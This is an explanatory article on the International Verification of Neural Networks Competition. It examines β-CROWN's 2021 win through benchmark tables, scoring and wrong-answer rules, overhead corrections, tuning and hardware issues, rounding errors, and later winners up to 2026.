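Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on the Base, Wide and Deep networks from the 2020 competition, with the same 100 properties per network and the same one-hour limit. Each property concerned one image and one wrong class. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
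| Branch and bound with linear programming (BaBSR) | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| α-CROWN with splitting, from Xu and colleagues | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| BaDNB, from the Oxford group behind OVAL | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The results in the first three rows come from other papers and were run on different machines. The difference in hardware is unlikely to explain a factor of almost 500 between the first and last rows on Deep, but it could affect the comparison with BaDNB.

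The averages also depend heavily on the few properties that timed out. If each timeout counts as a full hour, β-CROWN's three timeouts on Base account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average, and the other 97 properties averaged about 10.5 seconds.

Wang and colleagues' tests of their program with different settings are better evidence of what made it fast. On Deep, the average was 47 seconds on one CPU core and 5.7 seconds on a GPU, with the same number of cases. On Base, the properties it settled took about 110 seconds each on one core and 10.5 on the GPU. Using 16 cores instead of one reduced the overall average on Base only from 249 to 223 seconds, possibly because of limits in PyTorch, the software library it uses. A program like this would have gained little from the 48 virtual CPUs of the competition's other machine.

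They also switched α and β off in turn. On Wide, the program left four properties unsettled when it optimised only α, and two when it optimised β, with or without α.

In a second set of experiments, they stopped the search early and counted how many images it had proved robust by then. In one, they compared β-CROWN with PRIMA, the joint relaxation that ERAN uses, on 1,000 images for each of nine networks. On a small convolutional MNIST network, β-CROWN proved robustness for 72.7% of the images and PRIMA for 59.8%. An attack showed that no method could exceed 73.2%, so β-CROWN left only 0.5% of the images unresolved. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, both methods proved robustness for 24.8% of the images, which was the maximum possible.

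The other comparison was with SDP-FO, a method based on semidefinite programming that gives tight bounds but is very slow. The seven networks had been trained to resist attacks, but not to be easy to verify. On one MNIST network, β-CROWN proved 70.5% of 200 images robust, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. SDP-FO's reported result was 43.4%, at more than 20 hours per image. The gains were smaller on the other networks, some of which remained difficult to verify. On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN proved 46.5% of images robust and the attack failed on 65.0%, leaving 18.5% neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

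All these networks were image classifiers with ReLU activations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to guarantee for smooth activations. They also acknowledge that their method was still far from handling networks of the size used for ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs.

### The winner's method in a rival's tool

β-CROWN wasn't exclusive to the winner. OVAL's 2021 entry used it as its fast bounding method, as Bak and colleagues' description of the tool shows. Ideas also went the other way. β-CROWN's best results in the table above depend on filtered smart branching, a rule from the Oxford group for choosing which neuron to split. It makes a quick estimate for every neuron, then calculates actual bounds for the few most promising ones. With a simpler rule, β-CROWN's average on Base rose from 118 to 226 seconds.

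α,β-CROWN could also handle residual connections and sigmoid activations, which OVAL did not support, and it used Gurobi to tighten its bounds on small networks. Any gap between the two tools' scores is therefore weak evidence about β-CROWN itself.

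## What were the 2021 results, and how far can they be trusted?

α,β-CROWN won the 2021 competition with 779.7 of a possible 800 points. VeriNet came second with 705.0 and was the only one of the top four to run without a GPU. The table shows the final scores from Bak and colleagues. The last two columns count each tool's correct answers on the scored benchmarks.

| Place | Tool | Score | Scored benchmarks with results | Holds | Violated |
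|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 779.7 | 8 | 441 | 135 |
| 2 | VeriNet | 705.0 | 8 | 403 | 133 |
| 3 | ERAN | 643.4 | 8 | 372 | 134 |
| 4 (shared third prize) | OVAL | 581.8 | 7 | 315 | 134 |
| 5 | Marabou | 339.0 | 7 | 261 | 103 |
| 6 | Debona | 201.9 | 4 | 210 | 70 |
| 7 | Venus | 189.2 | 3 | 203 | 63 |
| 8 | nnenum | 184.6 | 3 | 175 | 60 |
| 9 | NNV | 57.2 | 5 | 135 | 0 |
| 10 | NV.jl | 48.1 | 2 | 86 | 11 |
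| 11 | RPM | 25.4 | 1 | 28 | 44 |
| 12 | DNNF | 24.3 | 5 | 0 | 55 |

The top four tools found almost the same number of violations but differed in how many properties they proved. α,β-CROWN proved 38 more than VeriNet.

α,β-CROWN came first on six of the eight benchmarks. nnenum won ACAS Xu, and OVAL won oval21, the benchmark its own team had proposed. The next table gives the percentages for the top five tools, with a dash where a tool had no results.

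| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN | OVAL | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 90.7 | 97.0 | 78.8 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| cifar10_resnet | 100 | 88.0 | 80.6 | – | 62.6 |
| eran | 100 | 87.8 | 70.1 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| marabou-cifar10 | 100 | 86.9 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 45.0 |
| mnistfc | 100 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 87.6 | 69.9 |
| nn4sys | 100 | 81.9 | 80.2 | 67.1 | – |
| oval21 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 52.4 | 100 | 38.4 |
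| verivital | 100 | 82.4 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 0 |

In the Stony Brook AI Institute talk *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (November 2021), Bak listed four challenges in running the competition: judging wrong answers, scoring tools that support different kinds of network, measuring overhead, and choosing common hardware. All four affect how meaningful the ranking is.

### Two third prizes and a new mnistfc winner

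The organisers gave two third prizes in the awards, which the Lu Jin Family Foundation sponsored. They first measured a single overhead for each tool, which gave OVAL 582.0 points and ERAN 581.1. The scores were so close that the order also depended on how the organisers judged wrong answers.

Using a single startup measurement was unfair to ERAN. On the ACAS Xu and eran benchmarks, ERAN ran without its GPU and started in 3.7 seconds, while on the others it needed 7.1. The organisers had subtracted the shorter time everywhere, which made ERAN look 3.4 seconds slower than it was on every GPU instance. According to the VNN-COMP results repository, they added a separate overhead for ERAN after the workshop, in response to feedback from the teams. ERAN's score rose by 62.3 points to 643.4, while OVAL's hardly changed. The corrected figures put ERAN clearly ahead, but it is uncomfortable that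 3.4 seconds per instance could account for almost a tenth of a tool's score.

The winner of mnistfc changed as well. The award certificate VNN-COMP (2021) issued on 19 July lists five category wins for α,β-CROWN, but mnistfc is not among them. Imperial College London's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* names VeriNet as the winner of that category. In the later report, Bak and colleagues instead give α,β-CROWN 772 points on mnistfc and VeriNet 716. The repository notes mention the new overhead for ERAN and the removal of RPM's mnistfc results, but don't connect either with the new winner. Even if the two tools swapped their mnistfc scores, α,β-CROWN would still be first overall by 60 points.

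### Wrong answers without counterexamples

Since tools did not have to supply counterexamples in 2021, the organisers settled disagreements by comparing the tools' answers. They considered two rules. Under voting, the majority answer was treated as correct. Under "odd one out", which they used for the published benchmark scores, an answer was treated as wrong only if a single tool disagreed with all the others. An instance did not count under this rule if at least two tools gave each answer, or if only two tools answered and they disagreed.

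Both rules can penalize a correct tool. Suppose three tools share a bug and wrongly report that a property holds, while a fourth finds a real counterexample. The fourth tool loses 100 points under either rule. This could easily happen, since several tools shared methods or code. If a fifth tool also finds a counterexample, voting still treats the three faulty tools as correct, whereas odd one out drops the instance, so the faulty tools lose no points. Neither rule catches a mistake that no other tool contradicts.

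The organisers counted 58 wrong answers under the "odd one out" rule: 26 by Marabou, 14 by Debona, 12 by NNV, 5 by NV.jl, 1 by Venus and none by the top four tools.

Marabou made all its mistakes on verivital, where its score was

34 × 10 − 26 × 100 = −2,260.

α,β-CROWN settled all 60 verivital instances, 53 as holding and 7 as violated. Marabou agreed on the 7 violations and on 27 of the proofs, so its 26 wrong answers must have been false alarms, violations it reported where α,β-CROWN had a proof. NNV made the opposite mistake. Its score fits 53 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, which means that it answered "holds" on every instance, including the seven that five other tools reported as violated. That is the more dangerous error. A false alarm costs an engineer some time, but a false proof can let a faulty network into use.

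Both tools received 0% on verivital, the same as if they had not entered. If Marabou had answered "unknown" on those 26 instances, its other 340 points would have earned it 48.3%, and it would still have finished fifth.

NNV's result on oval21 is harder to interpret. It got credit for 16 proofs, compared with 12 each for OVAL and α,β-CROWN, but its score also implies two wrong answers. Some of the extra proofs may be false too. The organisers counted them as correct because the other tools' answers, if any, gave no grounds to reject them.

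The organisers changed the rule the following year so that, when tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce a valid counterexample or take the penalty (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). This rule would have settled Marabou's 26 disputed answers at once. In 2023 the penalty rose from 100 to 150 points, so a guess now gains points on average only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16.

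A false "holds" can still go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the α,β-CROWN team discovered such an error in Marabou, which came second that year. On one benchmark, the Gurobi solver could wrongly return to Marabou that no counterexample existed. Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks, part of the competition by 2026, that were designed to expose mistakes like this. One turns 100 logic formulas with known answers into networks, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Ladner and colleagues also hope that tools will eventually have to supply a checkable proof whenever they answer "holds".

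### Broad tools and specialists

nnenum won ACAS Xu and finished eighth. It had results on only two other scored benchmarks, and its 184.6 points are the sum of 100, 66.3 and 18.3. Venus, also with three benchmarks, came seventh. Marabou finished well above both because it entered seven, although it averaged only 48% on them, against 62% for nnenum and 63% for Venus.

The same effect explains most of the gap between α,β-CROWN and OVAL. OVAL did not support the residual connections in cifar10_resnet or the sigmoid network in eran. On the other six benchmarks it scored 544.9 points, ahead of VeriNet's 529.2 and only 34.8 behind α,β-CROWN, so about 163 of the 198 points between the two tools came from the other two. That difference matters to someone who needs to verify a residual network, but it is little evidence of how the tools compare on ordinary ReLU networks.

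König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, object that an overall ranking gives the impression that one tool is best at everything. They ran several verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time, and no tool was best on every instance. They also found that in the 2022 competition, nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. Running several verifiers in parallel could therefore solve more instances than running the winner alone.

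On the mnistfc benchmark in 2021, ERAN and Debona each found 22 violations. α,β-CROWN, the winner, found 21, so it missed at least one that ERAN found and at least one that Debona found.

In 2024 the organisers split the competition into a regular and an extended track (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. This makes it harder for one team's unusual network type to decide the main ranking, though a tool that supports few benchmarks still can't place high.

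### What if speed had not counted?

The unscored benchmark cifar2020 shows how much the time bonus could matter. α,β-CROWN settled 190 instances and OVAL 187, but OVAL had more points, 2,209 to 1,996. OVAL was fastest or tied for fastest on 174 instances, and α,β-CROWN on 43. OVAL's larger time bonuses outweighed α,β-CROWN's three extra answers, which added at most 30 points.

The organisers dropped the time bonus in 2023. A year earlier they had also stopped giving only one point for easy violations, so every correct answer is now worth ten points. It is possible to apply these later rules, including the larger penalty, to the answers from 2021:

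| Tool | Score under the 2021 rules | Score under the later rules |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.7 | 800 |
| VeriNet | 705.0 | 731 |
| ERAN | 643.4 | 670 |
| OVAL | 581.8 | 594 |
| Marabou | 339.0 | 372 |

Without the speed bonus, the order stays the same, and α,β-CROWN is first or tied for first on every benchmark. ERAN also beats OVAL without the overhead correction. Teams might have set up their tools differently if speed had not counted, but the bonus clearly did not decide who won.

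### Home benchmarks, tuning and hardware

Competitors proposed seven of the eight scored benchmarks and could have chosen networks that suited their own tools. α,β-CROWN and OVAL each won the benchmark they had proposed. On their own benchmarks, VeriNet came second, ERAN third, and Marabou and NV.jl both fifth. NNV scored zero on verivital, which its own group had proposed. Without its own benchmark, cifar10_resnet, α,β-CROWN would still have beaten VeriNet by 63 points.

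Tuning is a bigger problem for anyone choosing a tool. Many of the best verifiers combine several methods, each with its own settings, and Brix and colleagues warn in their summary of the first three years that a tool's performance can vary a lot with these settings. The developers chose them for each benchmark, but an ordinary user may not know how to do the same for a new network. For this reason, König and colleagues ran their own tests from the point of view of someone who uses a verifier without tuning it. Their tests and the competition measure different things, and their tests better match the situation of a user without expert help.

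Since 2022, every benchmark has had to generate new random instances for the final run, but teams may still tune their tools to each benchmark. Good results seem possible without tuning. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, and its developers say in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it needs no tuning.

The weak CPU in the 2021 GPU machine became less of a problem in 2022, when the organisers added a machine with 32 virtual CPUs and a newer GPU at about the same price. VeriNet moved to the new machine and came third.

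König and colleagues raise a different objection, which favours the CPU tools. A verifier that needs only one core can work on many instances at once, while a GPU tool uses the whole GPU for a single instance. The competition ran instances separately. A company with thousands of properties to check might care more about how many it can settle in a day, and on that measure a CPU tool could compare better with GPU tools than it did in the competition.

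### Rounding errors

Brix and colleagues believe that few or none of the tools in the first three competitions were fully protected against rounding errors. ERAN came closest, but its protection made it much slower. The 2021 rules did not reward ERAN for the protection, since a tool lost points for a false proof only if other tools contradicted the proof.

Requiring counterexamples exposed the rounding problem. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so an input that violated a property on one machine might not violate it on another. They published one ranking with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by at most 0.000001. α,β-CROWN won both, but NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

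A tolerance can also change the problem. If the allowed pixel change is 0.01, accepting a counterexample with a change of 0.0100001 enlarges the set of allowed inputs. One tool could then prove the original property while another "violated" it, and both would be right under the rules. Since 2026, the rules have required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise tools that answered "holds".

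### Progress since 2020

Bak and colleagues reported significant progress in scalability and speed on ACAS Xu and the CIFAR-10 networks. They could not say how much of the progress came from better algorithms, because in 2020 every team had used its own machine.

In 2020, nnenum was the only tool to settle every ACAS Xu instance. In 2021, four tools, including nnenum, got credit for 185 of the 186 instances, with less than two minutes for each. This suggests the other three had caught up, though the common hardware may have helped some of them.

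The β-CROWN paper offers better evidence that the algorithms had improved. On a single CPU core, β-CROWN took less than half as long on average as OVAL had in 2020 on the Base and Deep networks. No team in 2020 reported using a machine with fewer than four CPUs, so better hardware is unlikely to explain the gain.

The organisers kept cifar2020 as an unscored benchmark in 2022 to track the field's progress. Brix and colleagues point out that so few of its instances remained unsolved by then that it could hardly measure further improvement.

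### The winners after 2021

α,β-CROWN has won every competition since. VNN-COMP (2022) announced it as the winner ahead of MN-BaB, a new tool from ETH Zurich, where part of the ERAN team worked. The reports for the following years give these placings, with the regular track counting from 2024:

| Year | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | PyRAT |
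| 2024 | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |

These wins came under stricter checks on counterexamples, a wider choice of machines and, from 2023, no reward for speed. The wins make it less likely that α,β-CROWN first won because of a quirk in the 2021 rules. But they are only indirect evidence about the 2021 version, because the team added new methods in the following years.

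In 2026, α,β-CROWN narrowly beat Vibecheck, scoring 2,344.0 points out of 2,400 to Vibecheck's 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook had built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Bak's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.
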